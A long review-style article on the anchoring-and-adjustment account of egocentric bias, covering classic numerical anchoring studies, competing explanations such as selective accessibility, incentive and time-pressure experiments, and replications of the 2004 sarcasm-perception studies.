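# Anchoring and adjustment as a model of egocentric bias in judgement, and its neural basis

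## Anchors, adjustment and egocentric bias: what the terms mean

People's estimates of what someone else thinks, feels or knows tend to be too close to their own view. Psychologists call this egocentric bias. One explanation is that people start from their own view, the anchor, and adjust away from it, but not far enough. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed anchoring and adjustment in 1974 to explain how people estimate numbers, and other psychologists later applied it to guesses about other people's minds.

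Gilovich, Medvec and Savitsky (2000), in *The Spotlight Effect in Social Judgment*, had students at Cornell University put on a T-shirt with a large picture of the singer Barry Manilow, which most students there would have found embarrassing to wear. Each of the 15 wearers briefly entered a room where a few other students were filling in questionnaires. After the wearer left, an experimenter asked them how many people in the room could say who was on the shirt. The wearers guessed 46% on average, twice the true figure of 23%.

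Thirty other students watched a videotaped re-enactment of the scene and guessed much lower than the wearers, so the wearers' error did not come from a general misconception about how much people notice. On the anchoring account, a wearer starts from how conspicuous the shirt feels to them. They then lower the estimate because they know that other people have less reason to care about the shirt, but they stop too soon.

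Gilovich and his co-authors looked for signs of this process in two further studies. In one, they asked 44 wearers of another embarrassing shirt whether they had thought of any other number before answering. Thirty-two had. Two of them had considered numbers both above and below their answer, and 23 of the other 30 had considered a higher number and then come down. In the other study, some wearers sat alone in the Manilow shirt for 15 minutes before they entered the room. They guessed that 37% of the observers could name the singer, while wearers who went straight in guessed 51%. The wearers who waited had presumably got used to the shirt, so they started from a lower anchor.

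Both results fit the account, but neither establishes it. The experimenters themselves acknowledged that people are poor at reporting their own thinking. The effect of the delay also has another possible explanation, called weighted integration. A wearer who simply averaged "this shirt feels very conspicuous" with "people don't notice much" would also give a lower figure once the feeling had faded, without adjusting step by step. Four years later Epley, Keysar and colleagues, including Gilovich, wrote in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004) that nobody had yet reported direct evidence for the anchoring and adjustment mechanism.

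### The wheel of fortune

The original anchoring experiment tested estimates of quantities, not judgements about other people's minds. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes how participants estimated percentages, such as the percentage of United Nations members that are African. For each question, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then made their estimate by moving up or down from it.

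Groups that started from 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and groups that started from 65 gave a median of 45%, even though the starting numbers came from spinning a wheel and had no bearing on the United Nations. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

People can also generate an anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Five seconds is too short to finish the calculation, so the students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upward. Those numbers have a larger product in the descending version, and the median estimate was 2,250 for that group, against 512 for the ascending group. Both were far below the correct answer of 40,320. Psychologists distinguish a provided anchor, such as the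 number on the wheel, from a self-generated anchor, which a person brings to mind unprompted. A person's own opinion is a self-generated anchor, and people may treat the two kinds differently.

### The effect and the process

Tversky and Kahneman used "anchoring" for the effect they observed, in which different starting points lead to different estimates, each biased towards its starting point. They explained this effect as adjustment that stops too early. Because the two terms so often appear together, it is easy to mistake evidence of anchoring for evidence of adjustment.

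The anchoring effect is well established. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), Schley and Weingarten gathered 2,601 measurements and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. It stayed large after they adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They also found weaker effects, or none, when the anchor was a random number, which casts some doubt on the wheel of fortune experiment, the most famous demonstration of anchoring. FORRT's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a successful 2014 replication of a different experiment, published by Jacowitz and Kahneman in 1995.

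The process is much less certain. In the wheel experiment, the instructions told participants to move up or down from the number, so the results cannot show that people do this unprompted. Estimates could also end up near an anchor for other reasons. Considering whether the answer could be 65 may bring to mind facts that fit with 65, which psychologists call selective accessibility. You may also take the number as a hint. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes that people dislike answers that feel like too big a move. In one of its studies, participants adjusted less after considering whether the outcome would fall within a smaller distance of the anchor. Some of these mechanisms could operate together, and Simmons and colleagues (2010) regard selective accessibility and adjustment as complementary. They use "anchoring" only for the fact that irrelevant values can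 influence estimates.

If adjusting away from an anchor takes time, people with less time should end up closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, using four preregistered experiments with 898 participants in total. Anchoring was clear in two of the experiments, and a time limit did not strengthen it in any of the four.

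Their first experiment supports this result but has a weakness. The 180 participants estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below a figure that was half or double the correct one. The anchoring effect was clear, with estimates about 1,570 km longer after the high figures than after the low ones. About half the participants had two minutes for a list of 30 rivers, and the anchors did not affect their estimates significantly more than those of the other participants. But most people with the time limit got through only 12 to 17 rivers, in a median of 124 seconds, while nearly everyone without it finished all 30, in a median of 266 seconds. That is roughly seven to ten seconds a river with the limit and nine without, so the limit may hardly have hurried anybody, and the participants who had it did not report feeling more rushed. The other experiment with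 clear anchoring avoided this problem by limiting the time for each question, and it found no effect of time either. The experimenters provided the anchors in all four experiments, so the results don't show what people do with anchors they come up with themselves.

Someone who starts from an anchor and keeps adjusting until they reach their best estimate will show no bias, so an unbiased answer does not rule out adjustment.

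### What counts as egocentric bias

Egocentric bias here means the tendency to judge others' thoughts, feelings or knowledge as closer to one's own than they are. Some reliance on one's own view is sensible, because people have much the same senses and often react similarly, but the bias is relying on it too much.

Egocentric bias has four main forms. In the false consensus effect, people overestimate how many others share their opinions or would make the same choices, though researchers dispute how much of this is really an error. In the curse of knowledge, people who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it, as when a teacher overestimates how clear a lecture was. In the illusion of transparency, people overestimate how much their inner states show. Gilovich and co-workers found that people who had to lie overestimated how obvious their lies were. In the spotlight effect, as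 in the T-shirt case, people overestimate how much others notice their appearance and actions.

The anchor differs between forms of egocentric bias. It can be one's own opinion, knowledge or feeling, or how much something stands out to oneself. All four forms are errors about what other people think, know, feel or notice.

Many writers use "egocentric bias" more loosely, for an inflated opinion of oneself or of one's share in joint work. An influential 1979 paper by Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly showed that people tend to overstate their own share of a joint task. That is a mistake about what happened, whereas the spotlight effect is a mistake about what other people noticed. Gilovich and colleagues describe their work as continuing Ross and Sicoly's, so the two ideas are related, but a person can have one bias without the other.

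Another of the spotlight studies helps to distinguish vanity from an anchor in one's own experience. In 42 small groups, 193 students discussed the problems of inner cities and drafted a policy statement. Each then predicted how the group would rank its members on several points, with rank 1 for whoever stood out most. For advancing the discussion, the students expected an average rank of 2.69 and received 2.84, slightly less credit than they expected. For speech errors they expected 2.30 and received 2.96, so their slips stood out a good deal less than they thought. Vanity would explain only the first result, whereas an anchor in one's own experience would explain both, since speakers are acutely aware of stumbling over a word.

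### What the explanation commits its holder to

The description "people are biased towards their own view" is compatible with many theories. Epley and his co-authors meant adjustment as a literal account of what happens in the mind. Their model consists of three claims, each of which could be wrong even if the others are right.

The first claim is that people begin with their own view when considering someone else's, and only afterwards allow for differences. If they took the other person's situation into account from the outset, this claim would be false, even if their final answers were biased.

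People then correct their estimate in steps that take time and effort, a process called serial adjustment. They move some distance from their own view, check whether the new estimate could plausibly be the other person's, and move again if it could not. People should therefore be more egocentric when they are hurried or distracted, and less so when they take their time. A simple projection theory, in which people just assume that others are like them, does not include this effortful correction.

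Finally, the correction stops short because people settle for the first estimate that seems good enough, which Herbert Simon called satisficing. This explains why the errors all fall towards the starting point. Suppose a T-shirt wearer would find any figure between 20% and 50% believable, and that 35% would be the best estimate. The wearer starts at 90%, tries 70%, finds both too high, then tries 50%, which seems possible, and stops. Someone with the same beliefs who started at zero and worked upwards in the same steps would stop at 20%. Both answers are reasonable, but each is at the edge of the believable range nearest its starting point. Time pressure would increase the error by making people less choosy, so a hurried wearer might accept 70%.

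Epley and colleagues proposed the model for cases where one's own view comes easily to mind and the other person's has to be worked out. It should apply less to family and close friends, whose views people often already know, and to groups so different that one's own view seems irrelevant. A logger guessing what environmentalists think probably relies on a stereotype of them, not on the logger's own opinions. In disputes like that, partisans tend to overestimate how far apart the two sides are, which is the opposite of egocentric bias.

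## Estimating numbers: when people adjust from an anchor and when they do not

By about 2000 many psychologists no longer believed that people adjust away from a number that an experimenter gives them. The main reason, according to *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson, 2010), was that rewards for accuracy rarely helped. If people stop adjusting because it takes effort to go on, a reward should make them move further from the anchor. Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson reviewed the evidence in 2002 and concluded that incentives reduce anchoring "very little if at all". Warning people about the bias did no better in experiments that Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack published in 1999.

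Adjustment also did not easily explain why believable anchors affect estimates. If people move from the anchor to the nearest edge of the range they find plausible, they should adjust only from anchors outside that range. In a 1987 study by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, people estimated the price of a house listed at $74,900 after seeing one of four figures between $65,900 and $83,900. The figures swayed their estimates, even though all four were reasonable prices.

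### Selective accessibility

Mussweiler and Strack had already offered a different explanation, selective accessibility, which needs no adjustment. Suppose someone asks you whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles. If you know its length, you simply compare the two numbers. If the figure were 25,000 miles, you would only need to know that no river is that long. With a believable figure and no exact knowledge, you consider whether the river could be 3,000 miles long by looking for facts that would fit. You might picture it running from the north of the United States to the south. Those facts are still fresh in your mind when you give your own estimate, so you use them and end up near 3,000. An anchor of 200 miles would have made you think about how far Louisiana stretches from north to south instead. This account therefore gives no reason to expect a reward to make people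 adjust more.

Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), tested the idea in three experiments. In one, 32 students at the University of Würzburg were asked whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than either 150 metres or 25 metres. Half then estimated its height and half its width. Other students answered similar questions about Cologne Cathedral. When both questions concerned the same dimension, estimates were 1.75 standard deviations higher after the high figure than after the low one. When the dimension changed, the gap was only 0.24. The first question seems to have brought to mind facts about the gate's height, which are of little use for judging its width. If the number had simply stuck in the students' minds, it should have affected both estimates equally.

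In another experiment, 32 students at the University of Trier compared the winter temperature in the Antarctic with either −20 °C or −50 °C, and then estimated the temperature in the Antarctic or in Hawaii. Students who had seen the higher figure gave higher estimates for the Antarctic, which is the usual anchoring effect, but lower estimates for Hawaii. Strack and Mussweiler argue that people use facts about something very different as a standard of comparison rather than as evidence.

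The remaining experiment measured how long 67 students took to answer. A believable anchor, such as 550 km for the length of the river Elbe, should make people think hard during the comparison, which should save them time on the estimate. An absurd anchor, such as 45,000 km, should be easy to dismiss but leave them with no earlier thinking to use in the estimate. The students took roughly 7.2 seconds to compare the quantity with a believable anchor and 6.5 seconds with an absurd one. They then took about 4.4 seconds to give an estimate after a believable anchor and 6.6 seconds after an absurd one.

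These response times suggest that people call up relevant facts when they make the comparison. They do not show that the facts favour the anchor, because thinking about the Elbe in any way could speed up the next answer. The first two experiments were also small, with eight students in each group. Strack and Mussweiler allowed that people might still adjust from an absurd anchor to the nearest value they find possible, but the slow estimates after absurd anchors made them doubt that people simply stop there.

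### Anchors that people think of for themselves

Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich replied that researchers had been looking for adjustment in the wrong kind of question. Many Americans do not know when George Washington became president, but they know that the Declaration of Independence dates from 1776 and that he took office later, so they can start from 1776 and move forward. Someone who has to guess the freezing point of vodka can start from 0 °C, where water freezes, and go down. People choose these anchors themselves because they are near the answer, and already know that they are wrong. In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), Epley and Gilovich reported that people adjust from anchors like these, but not from uncertain anchors that come from an outside source.

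Their evidence began with *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, published in 2001. When asked how they had reached their answers, participants mentioned adjusting only from anchors they had generated themselves. In two further studies, some participants were asked to nod while answering and others to shake their heads. People nod when they accept something, so nodding should make them settle sooner on a value that comes to mind, and head-shaking should make them keep adjusting. The nodders' answers were closer to the anchor, but again only when they had generated it themselves.

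In 2005 Epley and Gilovich reported that paying people for accuracy and warning them about anchoring each moved their estimates further from self-generated anchors. Neither did so for provided anchors, as earlier studies had found. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) concluded that adjustment falls short because people satisfice, settling for an acceptable answer unless they are able and willing to look for a better one. Participants adjusted less when they had to keep something else in mind or had been drinking alcohol, and more if they had a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy thinking hard.

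Epley and Gilovich concluded from this that people adjust from anchors they generate themselves, while provided anchors bias them through selective accessibility. Most researchers accepted this distinction for several years.

### Knowing which way to adjust

Simmons and his co-authors thought the division rested on a mistake about what careful people do. Someone with no idea how many hairs a buffalo has might hear the number 500,000 and guess 520,000. If they then learn that they will be paid for accuracy, they have no reason to go higher, and may move back towards 500,000 because they suspect they went too far or in the wrong direction. If the number had been 10, they would know that the answer was far higher, and the money might well encourage them to move further from it.

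A reward should therefore increase adjustment only for people who know which direction to adjust in. People usually don't know this when an anchor is provided, but they choose self-generated anchors because they know whether the answer is higher or lower. Simmons and colleagues confirmed this difference using Epley and Gilovich's questions. On a seven-point scale, 105 people rated their certainty about the direction at 5.60 on average for self-generated anchors and 4.56 for provided ones.

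Simmons and his co-authors also asked 179 undergraduates to estimate the distance from Detroit to Phoenix and the population of Colorado, with an anchor for each, and then whether they thought their first estimate was too high or too low. For the distance, only 27% of those who had to work out for themselves which direction to adjust believed that they had stopped too close to the anchor, compared with 51% of those who had been told the direction. For Colorado the figures were 31% and 48%. They acknowledged that the roughly even split among the informed students could not explain why rewards normally increase adjustment from self-generated anchors. In a second version, which told participants that the anchors were uninformative, a clearer majority thought they had not adjusted far enough.

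To test the effect of rewards, Simmons and his co-authors gave 249 undergraduates ten questions with provided anchors and offered half of them the chance of a $100 prize for the most accurate answers. They told some students whether the answer was above or below the anchor ("The length of the Mississippi River is greater than 1,200 miles") and asked the others to judge this. They measured the bias with an anchoring index, which divides the difference between the average estimates after a high and a low anchor by the difference between the anchors. The index is 0 if the anchors have no effect and 1 if the estimates are as far apart as the anchors. It averaged 0.32 for students who knew the direction and 0.51 for those who did not. The prize reduced the index on all ten questions for students who knew the direction but made no difference for the others. This difference in the prize's effect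 only just reached statistical significance, but two further experiments with provided anchors gave the same pattern.

In the most informative experiment, Simmons and his co-authors asked some people for the highest body temperature ever recorded in a human and others for the average body temperature of a bobcat. Both groups were likely to start, on their own, from normal human temperature, about 98.6 °F. People know that the record must be higher, but few know whether bobcats are warmer or cooler than humans. Everyone answered once without a reward and could then revise the answer for a chance to win a $100 gift card. Those estimating the human record moved 0.24 standard deviations further from the anchor, and those estimating the bobcat's temperature moved 0.21 standard deviations back towards it. These results come from 225 of the 331 participants, because the researchers excluded people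 who had looked up the answer, did not know normal body temperature, or said that they had not thought of it.

Simmons and his co-authors concluded that people adjust from both kinds of anchor, and Lieder and colleagues later built a sampling model that also treats the two kinds alike. The experiments with rewards show that effort changes people's answers and that the change depends on what they know, but not that people adjust in steps, as serial adjustment claims. Someone who thinks harder about the highest human temperature may instead remember hearing of a fever of 108 °F and give that more weight, which would be weighted integration.

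### Replications and recent evidence

The anchoring effect has held up well outside the laboratory. Yasseri and Reher (2019), in *Fooling with facts*, ran an experiment inside a mobile game whose players predict things like flight times and share prices. Over a month, 549 players made about 13,000 predictions. Players who unlocked an extra hint saw either a high or a low figure, such as the longest or shortest time a flight had taken in the past ten days. The anchoring index averaged 0.61. These hints were all true, so it made sense to rely on them to some extent. Players were swayed more when the hint was a made-up prediction by a member of the game's staff, which suggests that people treat some anchors as advice. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, note that anchoring results are robust for classic estimation questions but inconsistent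 when people state how much they would pay for something.

Selective accessibility has fared worse. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, found support for it. They reasoned that the comparison should add nothing if the estimate would call up the same facts anyway, and the anchoring effect did disappear in that situation. But Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, ran four experiments with a test they regarded as a signature of the process, from Mussweiler and Strack's earlier study *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*. Neither these nor a fifth experiment with a different method produced evidence for selective accessibility. Harris and colleagues also considered the theoretical basis of some earlier tests shaky and advised researchers to stop using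 them for this purpose.

Bahník then tested the idea more directly. If comparing a quantity with a high anchor brings high examples to mind, people who have just made the comparison should name a high one when asked for an example. Bahník reported the result in *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*. In their 2025 paper on time pressure, Röseler and colleagues treat selective accessibility as falsified.

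Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025), in *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, used anchors to change people's beliefs without giving them information, in order to see how the beliefs affect decisions. They ran eight experiments with 3,299 participants in Israel. For example, they asked some participants whether the average household gives more or less than 120 shekels a year to charity, and others whether it gives more or less than 12,000. In the second of four rounds, people who had seen the higher figure gave estimates nearly seven times as high as those who had seen the lower one. Five to fourteen days later, 895 participants answered again without an anchor, and the high-anchor group's estimates were still about twice as high. The anchors changed beliefs about the quantity in question but not unrelated beliefs.

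The three researchers see both findings as support for selective accessibility. The findings do count against explanations in which the number only lingers in the mind or briefly changes how people use the response scale, but they are weaker evidence against adjustment. If people adjust from an anchor to estimate a particular quantity, the effect should be specific to that quantity too. And someone who settled on 5,000 shekels last week may just remember the answer, however they reached it.

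Another of their results even looks like adjustment. They asked 1,030 new participants about the chance of a recession, with anchors from 0% to 100% in steps of two. Every anchor from 0% to 40% led to much the same average estimate, about 43%. If people start below the range they find believable and adjust upward until they reach its lower edge, how far below they start should not affect their estimate.

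Epley and Gilovich's evidence for adjustment also has problems. Smith and Norris (2019), in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, repeated the 2005 warning experiment, which had tested 48 people at a Boston-area railway station. Their three samples had 207, 195 and 197 participants. The warning explained how an estate agent might rely too heavily on the price of the last house she had valued, and asked people to adjust enough. It slightly increased adjustment from self-generated anchors in one sample, slightly decreased it in another and had no effect in the third.

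Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, ran three more replications with 657 participants. Anchoring was robust, and mental load, warnings and need for cognition did not change it for either kind of anchor. FORRT's online record of replications of *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists this project as a mixed result and a 2021 attempt by Kroworsch and colleagues as a failure. The null result for need for cognition may partly reflect poor measurement. In one of the 2025 experiments, how far a person moved from one anchor barely predicted how far they would move from the next (average correlation 0.1). A tendency that varies so much from question to question is hard to link to a personality trait.

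The 2025 paper also turned insufficient adjustment into a formula. People make a number of steps of equal size (the strength), each after a pause of equal length. After time *t*, they have moved this far from the anchor:

- ⌊*t* / pause⌋ × strength, as long as *t* is less than number × pause;
- number × strength from then on.

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number of steps. Someone who moves 100 km every two seconds and stops after five steps will have moved 200 km after five seconds and 500 km after ten. A time limit makes a difference only if it falls before the last step. In the experiment with classic estimation questions, such as the height of the tallest redwood, participants took 4.2 seconds on average with a time limit and 9.9 without one, and the anchor influenced their estimates about equally in both conditions. Either four seconds was long enough for all their steps,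 or they took their steps faster under pressure, or they weren't adjusting in this way at all. Röseler and his co-authors recommended discarding the current version of the model, but they consider models of adjustment the most promising for future research. They point to a 2020 study by Frech and colleagues in which people negotiating a price recorded each step they took, and the steps all went in one direction and got smaller.

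### One's own view as an anchor

When people guess what someone else thinks, their own opinion is a self-generated anchor, the kind with the best evidence for adjustment. That evidence is narrower than it looked in 2006, since the effects of mental load and warnings have not replicated. Simmons and colleagues did replicate the effect of rewards when people estimated the highest human body temperature. None of the replications described here repeated the experiments with nodding and head-shaking.

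People also often know less about how to adjust from their own view than from an anchor like 1776. Everyone who starts from 1776 knows that Washington was elected later, but another person may share your opinion, in which case there is nothing to adjust. Even if you suspect that they don't, you may not know in which direction they differ. The student in the Barry Manilow T-shirt knew that the others would notice it less than the wearer did, much as people know that the highest human temperature is above the normal one. Guessing how much a stranger likes opera is more like guessing a bobcat's temperature, and on Simmons's account thinking harder might bring the guess back towards the guesser's own taste. Adjustment should therefore be easiest to detect where people know that the other person sees things differently, and in which direction.

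## Guessing how others will read a message: the 2004 experiments of Epley and colleagues

In most of the experiments by Epley and colleagues, participants knew something that the people they were judging did not. For example, if you know from background information that a remark is sarcastic, you also know that people without that information may take it at face value. You therefore know that you need to adjust your own reading to predict theirs, and in which direction.

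### Jump, test and stop

Suppose you read that Tom hated a comedian's show, then hear him tell a friend how hilarious the comedian was. You are asked how many of 100 people who know nothing about Tom's evening would hear the message as sarcastic. According to Epley and colleagues, you start near 100, because the message sounds sarcastic to you, and move down in jumps until you reach a number that seems believable.

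People should be less strict about what they find believable when they are in a hurry, and stricter when they have a reason to be accurate. Without clear evidence that the other person sees things differently, they assume that the person agrees with them and do not adjust.

The model of Epley and colleagues combines two rival theories of how people understand other minds. According to simulation theory, we imagine ourselves in the other person's place, and according to the "theory-theory", we reason from general beliefs about how minds work. In the model, people simulate to get their anchor and use their general beliefs to adjust from it. Van Boven et al. describe a similar process for emotions, in which people estimate how they themselves would feel in a situation, use that estimate as the anchor, and adjust it for differences between themselves and the other person.

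### Sarcastic messages

The researchers ran the first experiment at the University of Chicago with 72 undergraduates, and excluded two who were not native English speakers. The students read 12 stories about Tom, and after each one they heard a message he had left on a friend's answering machine. In one story, a woman called Gina recommends a comedian to Tom and his friend Steve. Some students read that Tom went to the show and laughed until his stomach hurt, and others read that he found the comedian arrogant and tedious. Everyone then heard the same message, in which Tom tells Steve in a rather flat voice that "you have to see him yourself to believe how hilarious he really is". Steve does not know whether Tom enjoyed the show.

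Thirty students judged whether Tom meant to be sarcastic, and the other 40 judged whether the friend would think so. The researchers scored "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0 and "no" as −1. Students who judged Tom's intention averaged 0.61 after unhappy events and −0.52 after happy ones. Students who predicted the friend's reading averaged 0.34 and −0.27.

The friend hears the same message either way and does not know what happened, so the event should not have affected the predictions. It did, but less than it affected the students' own reading. The gap between unhappy and happy events shrank from 1.13 in their own reading to 0.61 in their predictions, a little less than halfway to zero. Across the 12 stories, the event's influence on the students' own reading had a correlation of 0.70 with its influence on their predictions.

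Insufficient adjustment would produce these results, but so would weighted integration, as in the T-shirt studies. Epley and colleagues therefore tried to interfere with the adjustment process in the remaining experiments.

### Hurry, prizes and nodding

If each jump takes time, people in a hurry should make fewer jumps. Ninety-six other Chicago undergraduates heard the same messages and answered yes or no to whether the friend would hear sarcasm. Half were told to think carefully and take their time. The others had to answer as soon as they could after a beep, and within three seconds.

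The hurried students expected the friend to hear sarcasm in 66% of messages after unhappy events and in 28% after happy ones. The unhurried students expected it in 50% and 45%, respectively. Hurrying therefore moved the students' predictions towards their own reading in both kinds of story.

The five-point gap among the unhurried students was not statistically significant, so this group showed no reliable egocentric bias. Epley and his co-authors attributed this to the instruction to take their time, which the students in the first experiment had not received. This is compatible with their model, in which people who keep adjusting can adjust far enough. But the experiment had no group working at an ordinary pace, so some of the difference between the hurried and unhurried students may come from the extra care the unhurried students took.

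The hurried students took 820 milliseconds on average to give an answer that matched their own reading, and 1,013 milliseconds to give one that went against it. On the adjustment account, they needed the extra fifth of a second for further jumps. The delay could also come from indecision, since someone who weighs all the information at once will decide slowly when it is nearly balanced, and answers that go against one's own reading probably come mostly from such cases. Nobody missed the three-second deadline, and the average answer took about one second, so the instruction to be quick probably mattered more than the deadline.

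The cola experiment tested the opposite prediction, that people with a reason to make an effort will adjust further. The researchers approached 61 students leaving a dining hall at the University of British Columbia and offered them a chocolate bar for tasting Coke and Pepsi. The researchers told them which drink was which, and about four in five students then believed they could taste the difference. Each student estimated how many people who had not been told would identify the drinks correctly. About half the students could win a $50 gift certificate for the most accurate estimate.

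Students without the prize guessed 64.8% on average, and those with it guessed 54.4%. In an earlier test, half of 32 uninformed tasters had identified the drinks correctly, as expected from guessing. With so few tasters, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about two thirds, so the students without the prize were not necessarily wrong. The prize lowered the guesses whatever the true rate was. This effect agrees with the later finding by Simmons and colleagues that rewards increase adjustment when people know which direction to adjust, since students who had been told which cola was which knew that uninformed tasters would find the task harder.

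However, the prize may have worked in another way. A student who thinks about the question for longer may realise that someone who tastes no difference will still be right half the time, and so choose a figure near 50% without testing and rejecting any values in between.

To influence the plausibility test more directly, Epley and colleagues used the nodding and head-shaking method from Epley and Gilovich's work on numerical anchors. They told 53 Cornell undergraduates that the study was about headphones and played them part of Queen's "Another One Bites the Dust" backwards. Some people claim that the reversed chorus contains the words "It's fun to smoke marijuana". About half the students knew what to listen for and heard the clip three times, and 88% of them reported hearing the words. The others heard it once without a hint, and none reported hearing the words.

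The experimenters then told all the students, some for the second time, that some people can make out these words. The students estimated how many of 100 students without a hint would hear them, while either nodding or shaking their heads. If nodding makes people accept a value sooner, it should raise the estimates of students who had heard the words, because they should start with a high figure and come down. It should lower the estimates of students who had heard nothing, because they should start near zero and go up. A tendency to give bigger numbers while nodding could not produce both effects.

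The averages differed in the predicted direction in both groups. Students who had heard the words guessed 55% while nodding and 44% while shaking their heads. Students who had not heard them guessed 16% while nodding and 28% while shaking their heads. But each of the four conditions had only about 13 students. The overall pattern only just reached statistical significance, and neither difference was significant by itself.

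Nodding could also affect estimates without any serial adjustment. Epley and his co-authors cite research by Pablo Briñol and Richard Petty, who found that head movements affect how much people trust their own thoughts. If nodding makes people trust their own impression of the song more, they may give that impression more weight.

### Where people stop

None of these experiments shows why people adjust too little. Epley and his colleagues thought the reason was satisficing, meaning that people stop adjusting once they reach a plausible estimate. This should leave their estimates at the edge of the plausible range nearest their own view.

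To test this, they gave 78 Harvard undergraduates ten more stories about Tom, with e-mails instead of answering-machine messages. About half the students estimated what percentage of 100 people would take each e-mail as sincere. The others gave the lowest and highest percentages they found plausible. About half of each group had only three seconds for each answer. The table shows the average percentage of readers the students expected to take the e-mail as sincere.

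| | Single estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit, unhappy event | 60.77 | 59.26–73.16 |
| No time limit, happy event | 78.11 | 64.10–78.32 |
| Three seconds, unhappy event | 44.30 | 58.63–73.05 |
| Three seconds, happy event | 83.10 | 64.95–78.21 |

Without a time limit, the students' single estimates were almost exactly at the edges of the ranges. After an unhappy event, the e-mail seemed sarcastic to the students, and their average estimate was close to the lowest plausible percentage. After a happy event, it seemed sincere, and their average was close to the highest. The two ranges mostly overlapped, so the students would have been much less biased if they had moved a little further into them.

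Epley and colleagues argue that weighted integration cannot explain this. If people averaged their own reading of the e-mail with the knowledge that others lack the background, and gave their own reading too much weight, their single estimate would shift towards their own view. But the lowest and highest values they find plausible should shift in the same direction, so the estimate should stay near the middle of the range. For a range of 59 to 73 that would be about 66, but the students' average estimate was 61.

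The researchers had different students give the estimates and the ranges so that neither task would influence the other, but this means nobody knows where any student's estimate fell within that student's own range. The average estimate could lie at the edge of the range even if no student stopped at the edge of their own, for example if some gave estimates in the middle of their range and others gave very egocentric ones.

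The match with the edges is also less exact than it looks, because only 18 students gave single estimates without a time limit. The published statistics imply a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of four to five percentage points for the difference between their average and an edge. The middles of the ranges were only five to seven points from the estimates, so neither estimate alone is strong evidence that people stop at the edge.

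The event changed the single estimates by 17 points and the middle of the ranges by only five. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the difference between these two effects is a little over twice its standard error, so the single estimates were probably more egocentric than the ranges.

The students with three seconds to answer are harder to fit into the theory, because people who stop at the first plausible value should not end up outside the plausible range. After unhappy events, these students' average estimate was 44%, about 14 points below the lowest figure that the other students found plausible. After happy events, it was five points above the highest plausible figure, although the rise from the unhurried figure of 78% was not significant.

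Epley and his co-authors reply that people in a hurry accept values they would normally reject while adjusting. Time pressure had no detectable effect on the ranges, so the researchers conclude that people who give a range are not adjusting and may never consider very egocentric values.

This reply weakens their case against weighted integration, because that case assumes that people weigh the information in the same way for an estimate as for a range. If the two tasks involve different thinking, the weights may differ. Being asked for the lowest and highest plausible figures may make people consider both ways of reading the e-mail, and so give more weight to what others don't know. Being asked for a single estimate doesn't prompt them to do this, so their answer would stay closer to their own view.

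A supporter of weighted integration could explain the effect of hurry in a similar way, by supposing that the range question brings both readings to mind even when time is short. Satisficing is also harder to test if the standard for a plausible value can move, because the model could then fit estimates inside the range, at its edge or outside it. Researchers could learn more by asking the same people for both an estimate and a range, and varying which question comes first.

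### Repeating the experiments

All the participants in the 2004 experiments were students at four North American universities, and no experiment had more than 96 of them. Debby Damen and three colleagues at Tilburg University repeated the answering-machine experiment in Dutch with 211 students (*Can the curse of knowing be lifted?*, 2020). Other researchers had found that some messages in similar earlier materials sounded sincere or sarcastic even without background information, so the Tilburg team had other students rate several recordings of each message and used only the recordings that sounded ambiguous.

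Epley and colleagues replicated the original result. The students expected the friend to read the message somewhat as they did themselves, though they partly allowed for the friend's ignorance. Before each prediction, one group of 53 also had to say what the friend knew about the event, and the computer corrected them if they were wrong. This did not reduce the bias, so people can be fully aware that someone lacks their information and still allow for it too little.

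The same paper describes an experiment with 229 employees of a Dutch banking group, whose average age was 48. It repeated a 1994 study by Boaz Keysar, who also co-wrote the 2004 paper. The employees read two stories and rated an e-mail from 1 (very sincere) to 7 (very sarcastic). They rated the writer's intention at 5.33 after an unhappy event and 1.75 after a happy one, and predicted that the recipient would rate it at 3.07 and 2.11, respectively. The bias therefore exists outside universities, but it was fairly small here, since the employees expected the recipient to find the e-mail more sincere than sarcastic in both cases.

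Damen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues (2021), in *Lifting the curse of knowing*, tested whether feedback would reduce egocentric bias. Some participants learned whether their prediction was right, and others read how the friend had understood the message. Both groups revised their answers about that message to a similar degree, but only those who read the friend's interpretation became less biased overall. The researchers had expected explicit feedback about accuracy to work better. They did not aim to decide between adjustment and the rival view that people use their own and the other person's perspective at the same time.

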